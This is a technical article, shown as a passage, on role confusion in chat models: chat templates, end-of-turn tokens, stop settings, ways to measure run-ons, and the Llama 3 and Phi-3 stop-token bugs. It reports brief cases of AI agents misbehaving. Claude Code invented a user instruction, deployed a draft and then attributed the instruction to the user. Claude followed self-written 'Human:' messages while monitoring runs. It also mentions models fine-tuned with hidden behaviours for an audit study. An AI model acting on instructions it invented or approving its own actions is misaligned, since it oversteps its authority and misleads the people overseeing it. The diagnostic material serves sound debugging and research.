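# Role confusion in small language models that write the user's turns or lose track of who is speaking

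## How a chat model is told who is speaking

Role confusion is a failure in which a chat model, a language model that converses with people, loses track of who is speaking. The model may finish its answer, then write the user's next message and reply to it. It may speak as the customer when it was supposed to speak for the shop, or attribute something from its own earlier reply to the user. A small model here means one with up to about 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many such models run on a laptop or a single graphics card, with software that their owner has to set up.

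These failures are easier to understand once one knows how little separates the speakers in the text that the model reads.

### One string for everybody

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text x₁ … xₙ is therefore the product p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁), which has no variable for the speaker.

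*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) contrasts a model with a person, who can tell her own thoughts from someone else's speech because her thoughts do not arrive through her ears. A model receives the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the contents of a fetched web page and its own earlier replies as one continuous string. If someone deletes an exchange from that string, the model has no record that it happened.

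A chat model receives a conversation as a single string of text, though chat software hides this from its users. A developer normally works with a list of messages, each with content and a role, which is the party to whom the software assigns the text: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. A chat template is the rule that turns this list into the string. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of open models, stresses that the model still only continues a sequence of tokens. This is true of both small and large models.

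### A conversation taken apart

ChatML, short for Chat Markup Language, is a common template from OpenAI that marks the start and end of each message with two special tokens, im_start and im_end. A special token is a single vocabulary entry that developers reserve for structure, so it differs from the same characters typed by hand, as long as the software keeps the two apart. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the guide to a family of open models from Alibaba, lists a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens, of which 151,643 are for ordinary text. The other three are the two ChatML markers and a token that ends a document.

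Suppose a user asks whether the moon or the sun is bigger, and the assistant answers that the sun is. In ChatML, the string consists of these pieces, in order.

| Piece of the string | Its name | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| The start marker, the word "user", a line break | Role header | The software |
| "Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?" | The user's message | The person; the software copies it in |
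| The end marker, a line break | End-of-turn token (with a line break after it) | The software |
| The start marker, the word "assistant", a line break | Role header, here serving as the generation prompt | The software |
| "The sun." | The assistant's message | The model |
| The end marker | End-of-turn token | The model |

A role header is the group of tokens that opens a turn and names its role. An end-of-turn token closes the turn. The generation prompt is an assistant header with nothing after it, which the software adds so that the most probable continuation is a reply. Hugging Face warns that without it, the model may behave oddly, for example by continuing the user's message instead of answering it.

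The model generates only the words of the answer and the marker that ends them. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, the application always sets the role, and the model generates the content and a flag, end_turn, that returns control to the application. An earlier draft, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), shows a message as the model handles it, with the flag as one more special token at the end. The model therefore predicts the end of its turn the same way it predicts a word, and can get it wrong in the same way.

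In ChatML, the user and assistant headers start with the same marker and differ only in the ordinary word that follows it. Other templates separate the roles differently, as in Hugging Face's comparison of two small models tuned from Mistral-7B. Zephyr-7B has a distinct token for each role. Mistral-7B-Instruct wraps the user's message in a pair of instruction markers and puts nothing before the reply, so the closing marker also serves as the generation prompt. Neither model would perform well with the other's format.

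When the user writes again, the software rebuilds the string from the whole list of messages. The model's earlier answer is now part of the input, between a header and an end marker that the template supplies, and the role label in the header is the only explicit record of who wrote it. The software assigns that label, which usually matches the author but doesn't have to. OpenAI lets developers send "assistant" messages that no assistant generated, and Hugging Face describes a setting that lets a developer write the first words of a reply and have the model finish it. The user role also covers more than what people type. OpenAI describes it as a catch-all for data that a developer wants to provide, and Qwen's template passes the results of software tools to the model as a special kind of user message.

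### Why a base model writes the user's next line

A base model is a model trained only to continue text, before any fine-tuning for chat. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on how developers turn such models into assistants, gives the standard example. If someone types "What is the capital of France?", the base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because many documents contain lists of questions.

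A base model may also write the user's next line, because its training text includes interviews, forum threads, plays and chat logs, all of which have more than one participant. In a transcript where a question follows "User:" and an answer follows "Assistant:", the most likely continuation after the answer is "User:" again, followed by something a user would plausibly ask. A base model that writes this has predicted correctly. Stopping after the first answer would usually be a worse prediction, because few transcripts end there.

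A base model can stop by generating the end-of-sequence token, which it does where it predicts that a document is over. But ordinary pretraining text has no reserved token for the end of a speaker's turn. Qwen's guide describes one token that goes between documents in training and another that closes each turn of a conversation. Its complete example of a chat ends with both in succession. Other developers use one token for both purposes. In the template that Lambert prints for Tülu, another family of open models, the end-of-text token closes the assistant's reply. Much of the trouble in small models depends on which token a particular model learned for which purpose. The checks on templates and fine-tuning cover this.

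### From typed labels to special tokens

Role markers began as labels that users typed themselves. According to Ye and colleagues, a person who sent GPT-3 the question "What is 1+1?" in 2020 might get back "What is 2+2?", so people began typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. GPT-3's training text included dialogue, so the natural continuation was an answer. In 2022, ChatGPT's software began adding the labels itself, and users could not change them. OpenAI released ChatML alongside the ChatGPT programming interface in March 2023. In *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*, Rickard (2023) considered this more interesting than the large price cut that came with it. By that October, Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) listed typed labels, role tokens and ChatML as formats that were each used by at least one active model. It said that a single standard was an excellent idea but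 that it was too late to adopt one.

Anthropic's *Completions* describes an interface, now superseded, in which the developer types the entire conversation as a raw string with "Human:" and "Assistant:" labels. Anthropic's models stop on the "Human:" label, so a reply could end with the model starting the user's turn. The software then cut off the label and returned the text before it to the developer. Without this cutoff, the same model would go on to invent a user turn.

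### What chat tuning adds

A chat-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further on conversations so that it replies as an assistant. The training objective stays the same, next-token prediction, but two things about it change. The text now follows a chat template, and developers usually leave some tokens out of the score. The loss mask is the choice of which tokens in a training conversation the model learns to predict. Written out, training minimises

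L = −Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for one that does not. In pretraining every mₜ is 1. In chat tuning, Lambert explains, developers normally set it to 0 for the user's messages, so the model reads them as context without learning to write them. Some count every assistant reply in a conversation, others only the last. Whether the end-of-turn token falls on the counted side matters a good deal, as the chapter on fine-tuning takes up.

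The loss mask does not remove abilities the base model already had. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) tests this by giving a chat-tuned model the user's header and letting it write the user's turn.

Lambert includes an exercise that shows the change in a small model. The reader trains the one-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2 on human-written instructions and answers, and prints its replies to a fixed set of prompts every 50 training steps. At step 0 the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps it answers the same prompts concisely and stops at the end-of-text token. This is a classroom demonstration, and Lambert doesn't report how many replies end cleanly, but it suggests that a one-billion-parameter model can learn the convention quickly. That counts against the idea that small models lack the capacity to stop.

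Lambert also writes that modern models follow their chat format "with perfect consistency", which seems too strong for models of this size. In his next exercise, the reader varies the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The aim is to find which setting makes the model answer and stop cleanly, and which makes it overfit and produce "template-shaped slop".

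### How the turn changes hands

A chat-tuned model must learn to emit the end-of-turn token when its reply is complete so that the turn passes to the person. Suppose a model emits the token at the right place 95 percent of the time. If each reply is independent, the chance of no mistakes in a ten-reply conversation is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A model can therefore seem fine in a quick trial and still fail regularly in long use.

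The serving software has to stop generation after the end marker, because the model cannot stop itself and will produce another token if the software keeps running it. The stop condition is the set of tokens or strings at which the software ends generation. When developers still wrote ChatML by hand, Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* advised them to list the end marker as a stop sequence for this reason. According to Qwen's guide, most software frameworks check only for an end-of-sequence token, so Qwen registers its end-of-turn token as the end-of-sequence token.

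If the stop condition fails to end generation after the assistant's turn, the model will probably write a user header next, followed by something a user might say. This is because conversations in the training data alternate between user and assistant turns. The template that Lambert prints enforces this order by raising an error when the turns do not alternate.

The output may not show what ended a reply, because OpenAI strips the stop sequence from the text it returns, as Anthropic's older interface did. A separate field in the response can give the reason. Anthropic's guide to its newer interface lists "end_turn" for a turn that ended naturally and "max_tokens" for one that reached the length limit. The older interface gave the same reason for a natural ending and for a match with a developer's own stop string.

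Last, the software must wait for the user to type a message and put that text after the next user header. If the model's reply contains an invented user line and nobody removes it, the software will store the line as part of the assistant's message and send it back with the rest of the history. The model's next prediction will then be based partly on words no user wrote.

In a commercial service, the provider manages the template and usually the stop condition, and users cannot insert their own role tags. Ye and colleagues note that locally run models are an exception. Many people run small models this way, which makes whoever set up the model responsible for the template and the stop condition.

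## Recognising and counting the failures

People who run small models usually notice role confusion when a reply reads oddly. Several faults can produce the same odd reply, so identifying the fault before changing any settings saves time.

### The four failures

Suppose a bicycle shop uses a small model to answer its customers. The system message tells the model to speak for the shop, and a customer writes, "My rear brake squeals. Can you look at it on Thursday?" A good reply would be "Yes, we can see you at ten on Thursday", followed by the end-of-turn token.

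A run-on is output that continues after that point. In the simplest case, the model emits the end-of-turn token, opens a new assistant header and answers again: "Yes, Thursday at ten is free. Please use the side door." The customer sees one message that answers the question twice. The word "assistant" may appear between the two answers, because chat software can hide the header's special tokens but still show the role name, which is ordinary text.

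An invented user turn also comes after the end of the reply, but the model writes it as the customer. After offering ten o'clock, the model opens a user header and writes, "Ten is fine. What will it cost?" If generation continues, the model opens another assistant header and quotes a price that the real customer never asked for.

A wrong-party answer can have a normal header, length and ending. For example, a model acting as a bike shop's assistant might write, "Great, I'll drop the bike off at ten. Do I have to leave it overnight?" and stop, having answered as the customer. In a subtler case, the model still writes as the shop but argues for the customer, for instance by claiming that the shop charges too much. This failure can also occur when two models converse and one begins to echo the other.

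Misattribution is a mistake about who said something earlier. Suppose the model recommended new brake pads in its first reply. The customer later asks why the bill includes pads, and the model answers, "You asked for them in your first message." The model still speaks as the shop, but it has attributed its own suggestion to the customer.

Run-ons and invented user turns happen when the model fails to end its turn. In wrong-party answers and misattributions, the model confuses one party with another. A better stop condition would not remove these two errors, because they occur before the end-of-turn token.

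One output can show both problems. Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to preview an article and list its five worst errors. It found five typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied that the instruction had come from the user. Claude had invented a user turn and then apparently attributed it to Dwyer.

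The second half of that diagnosis depends on the software. If the program around the model had stored the invented line under a user header, the string would have contained a user message that asked for deployment, and Claude would have read it correctly. Dwyer's follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), at first attributes the error to the program labelling the model's internal messages as the user's. An update presents this explanation with less certainty, because readers had reported similar behaviour with other models and interfaces. Customers of a commercial service rarely see the string, which would show whether the program mislabelled the line, but someone who runs a small model can print it.

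### Printing the raw tokens

The first diagnostic step is to print the model's input and output with the special tokens visible. Software often drops these tokens when it turns output into text. In Hugging Face's library, turning off the setting skip_special_tokens keeps them.

The printout should give each token's number in the vocabulary as well as its text. An end marker that the model spells out in ordinary characters looks the same on the screen as the reserved token, but software that checks for the reserved token's number will ignore it. Recording why generation ended is also useful, because a short answer that reached the length limit probably has something after it that the screen does not show.

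| What the raw tokens show | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| An end-of-turn token, then more text | The serving software does not stop on that token | Compare the token's number with the software's list of stop tokens |
| Extra text with no end-of-turn token before it | The application uses the wrong template, or fine-tuning did not teach the model to emit the token | Run the developer's original model in its own template; if it stops properly, examine the fine-tuning data and loss mask |
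| A plain-text "User:" or "Human:" label | The prompt or training data contains typed labels, or someone has loaded a base model | Search the prompt and the data for the label, and confirm which version of the model is running |
| Correct headers and ending, but the wrong voice | The model has taken the other party's part, or the application has swapped two roles | Read the role of every message in the input, then repeat the test with a shorter history |
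| Correct headers and ending, but a false claim about who said something | The model has misattributed the words, or the software has stored them under the wrong role | Find the disputed words in the input and read the header above them |

An ignored end-of-turn token is usually the easiest of these to repair. It caused many of the run-ons that people saw soon after Meta released Llama 3, a family of open models.

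A missing end-of-turn token is harder to diagnose, because either the template or the training could be at fault. With a local model, the tester can distinguish the two directly by putting a conversation into the developer's own template, adding a complete reply without its end marker, and reading the probability that the model gives to the end-of-turn token as the next token. If the probability is high, say 0.9, the model has learned to end its turns with the token, and the application is probably building the wrong string. If it is close to zero across several replies, the fine-tuning is more likely at fault.

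### Reports from larger systems

Large commercial models also make these mistakes, so a small number of parameters can't be the whole explanation.

In the forum thread *Geimni 2.0 Pro Experimental Generating next User Prompt*, a user describes a Google model, since superseded, that answered a set of questions about a document the user had left out, then wrote the user's next message. In that message, the "user" promised to provide the text and then supplied it. In two later examples, the model completed a Spanish grammar exercise and then wrote congratulations on its own answers. The congratulations had no "User:" label, so a search for the label would have missed them.

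Another person in the thread had the same problem and reported that it went away when they regenerated the reply with a lower token limit. This is weak evidence of a cure, because a lower limit can cut off an invented turn without making the model less likely to write one.

Ye and colleagues mention a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command in its own turn, then follows it in later turns as if the user had given it. They consider this especially dangerous in agents, models that act through software tools, because people use the user role to approve consequential actions. A model that confuses the roles could supply its own approval. On the forum LessWrong, Young describes similar behaviour in Claude Code while it monitored training runs unattended. It wrote itself messages that began with "Human:" and followed an instruction in one of them to monitor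 differently.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes a related failure in speech. In rare cases during testing, the model's voice mode unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In the published recording, the model exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI trained the model on approved voices and added a separate classifier that checks the output as the model produces it and blocks any other voice. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4 percent of its alarms in English were false.

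This safeguard works because the assistant's voice is supposed to match one of a few recordings. Text has no comparable reference, so a wrong speaker is harder to detect automatically. None of these accounts gives the share of replies that went wrong, so they do not show whether large models fail less often than small ones.

### A worked count

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, show how to get from a strange transcript to a failure rate. They fine-tuned versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to have hidden behaviours that an automated investigator would try to find. As a quality check, a language model scanned 11,060 transcripts of these investigations for behaviour that nobody had planted. The only reproducible finding was that some models continued past the end of their turn and wrote a made-up user reply.

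A classifier built for this failure flagged 2,240 transcripts, or 20.3 percent. All but five came from models trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from examples marked as good or bad. The cause was a mistake in the data. On average, 11.2 percent of the KTO training examples had a user turn where the assistant's reply should have been, and all of these were marked as good.

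Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models, and tested the worst-affected one on 20 prompts, with 200 responses to each. Ten prompts came from conversations that had triggered the failure, and ten covered unrelated topics. The classifier flagged 66.3 percent of responses before the correction and 0.6 percent afterwards. Inspection showed that the remaining flags, about 24 out of 4,000 responses, were false alarms. The original Llama model and a version trained without KTO showed no failures on the same test, which makes the bad data a convincing explanation.

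The 20.3 percent and 66.3 percent figures are not comparable. The first is the share of transcripts, across all the models, that were flagged for at least one bad reply. The second is the share of single responses from the worst model, on prompts chosen partly because they had caused trouble. Any count for a small model needs to be reported with its unit and the source of the prompts.

### Choosing the prompts and the decoding

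The same procedure works for a small model and costs much less to run. The prompts must stay the same before and after a repair, as must anything else the repair does not deliberately change, such as the template, stop settings and length limit.

Some prompts should be single questions, and others should be conversations of several turns. A tester can write the earlier turns in advance, which gives every version of the model the same history, or let the model build the history from its own replies, which lets an early mistake affect later ones. A few very long conversations are also worth including, because Dwyer notes that in readers' reports the confusion tends to appear as a conversation approaches the most text the model can take in. The evidence is anecdotal, but the pattern is easy to test.

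Misattribution is easiest to count with a prepared history. The tester writes a conversation in which the user makes some suggestions and the assistant makes others, then asks the model which of them made each suggestion. A program can score the answers, and guessing will get about half of them right. A test for wrong-party answers should use two parties who want different things, such as a buyer and a seller. Otherwise a reply that serves the wrong party may look helpful.

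The method of picking tokens can greatly change the measured failure rate. Suppose that at the end of a reply the end-of-turn token has a probability of 0.95 and one other token has the remaining 0.05. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it ends the turn every time. Sampling at these probabilities fails to end the turn in one reply out of 20. Many applications sample at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, the odds of stopping rise from 19 to 1 to about 67 to 1 (19^(1/0.7)), and the failure rate falls to about 1.5 percent.

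If the end-of-turn token had a probability of 0.45 and another token had 0.55, greedy decoding would fail every time. A greedy test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is in use.

*Beyond the Assistant Turn* found that decoding settings had a large effect in its test with the user's header. With greedy decoding, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 never wrote a message that reacted to the assistant's answer to a school maths problem. At a temperature of 1.0, it did so 22 percent of the time. These figures are a good reason to count failures with both greedy decoding and the settings the application will use, though they do not predict how often a model will run on, since the test asked for a user turn.

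### Scoring the replies

A program can count most run-ons without judging meaning. It searches the output for tokens after the first end-of-turn token, for a new role header, and for lines that begin with "User:" or "Human:". It also lists the replies that reached the length limit. Plays and interviews will cause false positives, so prompts that ask for dialogue belong in a separate group.

The program should record both the displayed text and whether the model emitted its end-of-turn token. Software that stops on the text "User:" can hide every case where the model began to write the user's turn, as the cutoff in Anthropic's older interface did.

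Finding unlabelled user text, wrong-party answers and misattributions in free conversation requires reading the output. A second language model can do most of this reading if people check its work. The judge model in *Beyond the Assistant Turn* receives the question, the answer and the generated user turn, and returns a short rationale, a descriptive label and a yes-or-no verdict. The labels distinguish plausible follow-ups from failures such as copies of earlier turns or malformed text, so a person can see which kinds of failure make up the total.

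Cohen's kappa is a common measure of how well such a judge agrees with people. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The judge in *Beyond the Assistant Turn* reached 0.726.

A judge's kappa for one kind of failure may not hold for another. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) compared GPT-4o's judgements with people's on 100 random cases in each of three settings. Kappa was 0.917 in debates, where the model openly agreed or disagreed with a stated position. It fell to 0.690 for ethical questions and 0.631 for questions that rested on a false assumption, where both the users' statements and the models' replies were less direct. Role failures probably differ in the same way, because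 an invented customer message is much easier to spot than an assistant that leans slightly towards the customer. People should therefore check the judge on each kind of failure separately.

When failures are rare, the rate at which a judge agrees with a human is a poor measure of how well the judge detects them. If a model fails in 2 percent of replies, a judge that never flags anything will agree with a careful human 98 percent of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, will be zero.

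False alarms also matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of good replies. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, the judge will flag about 2.9 percent of replies, and more than two thirds of those flags will be wrong. A person should therefore read every flagged reply, and a random sample of the rest to find failures the judge missed.

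### How many trials are enough

Suppose a repaired model gives 300 replies and none of them fails. If each reply fails independently with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.0099. At 95 percent confidence, the model could still fail in about 1 percent of replies. At that rate, a ten-reply conversation has a nearly 10 percent chance of containing at least one failure.

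After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Showing that a model fails in less than 0.1 percent of replies therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The trials have to be independent for this to work. Running one prompt 300 times with greedy decoding normally produces the same reply each time, so it counts as a single trial. Sampling helps, but many samples from a few prompts mostly measure the model's behaviour on those prompts. If failure depends entirely on the prompt, a model that passes on 20 prompts could still fail on about 14 percent of similar ones (1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14), however many times the tester samples each. Testing 300 different prompts gives a better estimate of the general failure rate than sampling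 30 prompts ten times each.

A drop in failures after a repair can be due to chance. Suppose a model fails 6 times in 300 replies before a change and 2 times in 300 afterwards. If the change did nothing, each of the eight failures was equally likely to land in either run. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur in 74 of the 256 possible arrangements, or about 29 percent of the time. The tester would need more trials before calling the model repaired.

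## Checking the template and the stop condition

When a small model fails to end its turn, the software around it is the easiest thing to check. A fault in the template, the generation prompt, the encoding of special tokens or the stop condition can cause a run-on. The checks below cover these in order. None involves training, and most need only the printout of raw tokens.

### Is the model reading its own template?

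People miss a wrong template because it rarely produces nonsense. Raschka notes in a guide to instruction templates that a model can still answer when the prompt uses a format it was not trained on, especially if the request is simple. Instead, the model may echo the user, continue both sides of the conversation, print role markers, ignore the system message or stop in the wrong place.

A model tuned on ChatML learned to emit the im_end token at the end of replies that began after a ChatML header. If the application instead uses typed headings such as "### Instruction:" and "### Response:", the model may be more likely to end its reply with another heading than with im_end, and then write an instruction that nobody gave.

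Running the same model in a second program is a quick way to check whether the software is at fault. In *Chat Template is broken?*, Erland describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that ran to the token limit every time in llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers. The same model gave correct output in Hugging Face's library. Erland suspected the compressed 8-bit file, but a 16-bit file had the same fault. Another user ran a 5-bit version in a different program, with the ChatML template Erland had chosen, and it stopped normally. The weights and the compression are therefore unlikely causes.

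Small differences in a template are harder to notice than the wrong template. In *Welcome Llama 3*, Hugging Face tells developers to reproduce the template for Meta's models exactly. Poolside reports in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade the deployed model, though it gives no figures. Poolside trains its coding models by reinforcement learning on their own multi-turn attempts at a task. During this training, the programs exchange token numbers instead of text, because decoding tokens into text and encoding it again can produce different tokens. This means the training conversations can drift from the template customers use.

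It solves this by running the production template during training. After every generation step, the template rebuilds the conversation so far, with the model's raw output inserted unchanged into the assistant messages. The program then checks that the resulting string exactly matches the one recorded in training. The Laguna models are much larger than a small model (the smaller has 33.4 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for any one token), but the check would work at any size.

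Someone who has only downloaded a model can do a simpler check by rendering one conversation with the developer's published template and comparing the result, token by token, with the string their own program sends to the model. They should use the template from the exact model they are running, because *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) found different templates across four sizes of one family.

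### How much the right template matters

No published experiment seems to have counted run-ons in a small model under its own template and then under a wrong one. The belief that a wrong template causes them rests on the mechanism described above, practitioners' experience and users' reports. Researchers have compared templates in controlled tests, but they measured other things, and two of the results favour omitting the model's own template.

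*CaLLM* (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 the same tasks in its native template and in the Alpaca format, which uses typed headings. On one set of eight tasks, the mean score was 0.31 with Alpaca and 0.21 with the native template, and Alpaca did at least as well on every task. On a second set, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.35. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models, several of them small, on 200 maths questions each, with and without the chat template. All six were less accurate with the template.

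These results are a reason not to judge a template by benchmark scores. The scores are a poor measure of role confusion because a model can answer correctly and then write another question. The scorer may still give that reply full marks, depending on how it extracts the answer.

In the closest available test, *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) ran eight chat-tuned models of 1 to 9 billion parameters with and without their templates. On prompts that invited the models to talk about themselves, 53 percent of replies with the template contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI", against 36 percent without it. Claims to have feelings or experiences rose from 1 percent with the template to 15 percent without it. The direction was the same in all eight models. The template therefore affects how consistently a small model speaks as an assistant, which makes an effect on turn-taking more plausible.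 But Maczan's judge labelled broken or incoherent replies as a single group and did not count run-ons separately.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Power Chatbots for Collecting User Self-Reported Data* (2023) reports that chatbots built with written prompts on GPT-3, a large model, appended a predicted user reply to 6 of 3,916 chatbot turns, or about 0.15 percent. The study tested only one template, so it doesn't show how much the format contributed.

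A tester could fill the gap by running the same few hundred prompts through one small model, once with the correct template and once with the wrong one, and recording whether the model emits its end-of-turn token at the end of its first answer. The stop condition would be switched off, because its stop list may not suit the wrong template, and the tester could mistake that mismatch for the model's failure to end its turn.

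### Is the generation prompt there, and only once?

Suppose the bicycle shop's software omits the generation prompt. The string then ends with the customer's request for a Thursday appointment, perhaps followed by an end-of-turn token. If that token is also missing, the model may continue the customer's message with "Or Friday, if that's easier?" If the token is there, the model has to generate the next header itself. It may open an assistant turn and answer properly, with a stray "assistant" at the top of the reply, or it may open another user turn.

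The opposite mistake is to add the header twice. Unsloth (2025), a company that makes fine-tuning software, found that the template of Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 always added an assistant header, even when the software had not requested one. Most serving programs are designed to control whether the header is added. If a program adds its own header after the template's, the model receives two assistant headers in a row.

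Software may also leave out the header on purpose. When the last message in the list has the assistant role, Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline treats it as a reply the developer has started, removes the end marker and has the model continue it. If an application sends the history before adding the user's new question, the model extends its previous answer instead of answering the new question.

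In reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, the generation prompt can contain more than a header. Poolside's template adds an opening reasoning marker when the developer turns reasoning on and a closing one when the developer turns it off. A hand-written prompt that stops at the word "assistant" leaves this marker out. The printout should therefore show everything between the user's last word and the model's first, including whitespace.

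### Are the special tokens single, and not doubled?

The tokenizer, which turns text into token numbers, should encode each special token as its one reserved number. If it treats a marker as ordinary text, the model receives several tokens of punctuation and letters instead of the single token that marks a boundary. The model may then copy that pattern and write its own end marker in ordinary characters, which the software will not recognise.

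Special tokens are usually doubled when a developer formats the conversation and encodes it in separate steps, because the tokenizer adds its own set to those already in the template. Hugging Face recommends doing both in one call, or turning off the tokenizer's additions in the second step. An extra token at the start of the string may do little harm, but an extra end-of-sequence token after the generation prompt is worse because it marks the reply as finished before it starts. The model may then output nothing or begin a new document. Raschka lists the symptoms as empty output, repeated control tokens and odd continuations.

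The chat template itself can contain the fault. In its notes on Phi-4-mini, a smaller relative of Phi-4, Unsloth reports that it removed an extra end token from the template. But a string can correctly contain several end tokens. The question *Why does tokenizer.apply_chat_template() add multiple eos tokens?* concerns Llama 3.1's template, which puts one eot_id token after every message. A conversation of six messages should therefore contain six of them, with no two in a row.

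### Does the software stop on the token the model emits?

The last check is the stop condition. Forgather's *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that trains and converts models, explains how Hugging Face's library applies it. After each new token, the library compares that token's number with a list and ends generation if it finds an exact match. If the list has the wrong number, the model keeps generating past the end of its turn.

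This error is common because a model's folder usually has three files with an entry for the end token: the tokenizer file, the architecture file, and generation_config.json, which holds the settings for generation. Only generation_config.json controls when the library stops, unless it is absent, in which case the library uses the architecture file. Forgather describes a typical mistake in which a developer adds ChatML to a base model and updates the tokenizer file, but leaves the old end token in generation_config.json. Anyone who checks the tokenizer file will then see im_end and conclude that the settings are right.

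Printing `model.generation_config.eos_token_id` shows which tokens stop generation. If the value is empty, generation continues to the length limit. If it looks correct but the model still writes past the end of its turn, the program calling the library may be passing its own list of stop tokens, which replaces the one in the generation config file. Correcting the entry in that file is safe because training never uses it.

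### Llama 3 in April 2024

Meta's release of Llama 3 is a well-known example of a wrong stop list. The chat-tuned models ended each turn with eot_id, as their template specified, but the published generation settings listed only end_of_text, the token that ends a whole document. Software using those settings didn't stop at eot_id, so the model kept generating text after its answer was complete.

*Not stopping after first generation*, a post by Techinix, shows the 8-billion-parameter model continuing after it had finished its answer. Techinix gave the model five worked examples and a text to analyse, and it replied in the right format and emitted eot_id. It then opened a new assistant header and wrote an apology for a mistake that nobody had pointed out, with a "corrected" response. In another assistant turn it wrote, "Thank you for correcting me!" In the next it answered, "You're welcome!",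 and invited the user to share more texts.

The user had no chance to send any texts. Over the following turns, the model's messages included a request for the next text, "Waiting...", a complaint that nobody had provided one, a promise to wait patiently and a declaration of a stalemate. Eventually it wrote "Take care!" The next assistant turn began "You too!" and wished the user a great day, and the one after that was "You too! Bye for now!" The transcript ends just after another assistant header. By then the model had written 19 messages beyond the one Techinix wanted.

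All of these messages have the assistant's header, but they read like a conversation between two people. "You're welcome!" answers the thanks in the turn before it, and the first "You too!" answers "Take care!" The model may have treated its own previous message as someone else's, or it may have been replying to user messages that would normally have come in between but were missing from the string. The transcript fits both explanations. The model's first reply ended where it should have, but without the headers, the model seems to have badly lost track of who is speaking.

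Other people also got invented user turns because of this fault. In the discussion of abhi-db's *Update generation_config.json*, one person reported that the model failed to stop at eot_id and generated new text as the user.

The fix was to put both tokens on the stop list. The example code in Hugging Face's launch post already did this, under the name "terminators", so the problem remained for people who relied on the settings file instead of copying that code. The same post's command for chatting in a terminal writes eot_id as "eod_id". abhi-db proposed adding eot_id to the settings file, which made the workaround unnecessary, and Meta's maintainers pointed to that change when they closed Techinix's thread.

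Some people still had trouble after the correction. One no longer saw invented user text, but the output now ended in an endless series of eot_id tokens and assistant headers. Those headers had a colon after "assistant", which Meta's template does not include, so that person's program was probably building the string from its own template. Users of a popular web interface had to add eot_id as a custom stop string and turn off "skip special tokens", an option that presumably removed the marker from the text before the interface searched for it. People who had downloaded converted copies of the model needed new copies.

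The 70-billion-parameter version had the same fault. In *Please add eot_id as a stop token to the HF config*, omarkilani asked for the same correction, and another user confirmed that generation continued to the token limit. This model is almost nine times larger and failed for the same reason, so the failure was unrelated to size.

### Phi-3, Phi-4 and the choice of end token

Phi-3-mini, a small model that Microsoft released at about the same time, produced similar transcripts, but the explanation for them is much less satisfactory. In *Phi-3 gives multiple responses*, hugandfesse asked it how many people are in a room that starts with three after one person enters and another leaves. The model correctly answered three. After an end marker and an assistant marker, it gave an argument for four, then for three again, and its answer was still changing when hugandfesse cut off the transcript.

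Users blamed several things. Some said that llama.cpp had only just added support for Phi-3 and that files converted earlier were faulty. One person reported that the model worked well after updating. Another had tried about ten converted versions, all of which kept generating text past the end marker, and suspected Microsoft's fine-tuning. This person later found a version that worked. But a third user, jpohhhh, pointed out that its makers seemed to have trained it further with a different template, so its success proved nothing about the original.

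jpohhhh also made the most useful observation in the thread. Phi-3's reserved tokens have numbers from 32,000 upwards, and in these tests the model never produced any of them except, now and then, the assistant marker. The end markers on the screen must then have consisted of ordinary characters. That would happen if the program had also split the markers in the prompt into ordinary text and the model had copied them. It could also happen if the fine-tuning had gone wrong. Printing the token numbers of the prompt would have helped to separate the two, but nobody posted them, and Microsoft closed the thread without an explanation.

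People also argued about which end token Phi-3's files should declare. Microsoft's generation settings listed several, including one meant for the base model. A critic objected that a stop list should not contain a token the chat model would never generate. The objection sounds reasonable, but what happened to Phi-4 shows the risk of following it.

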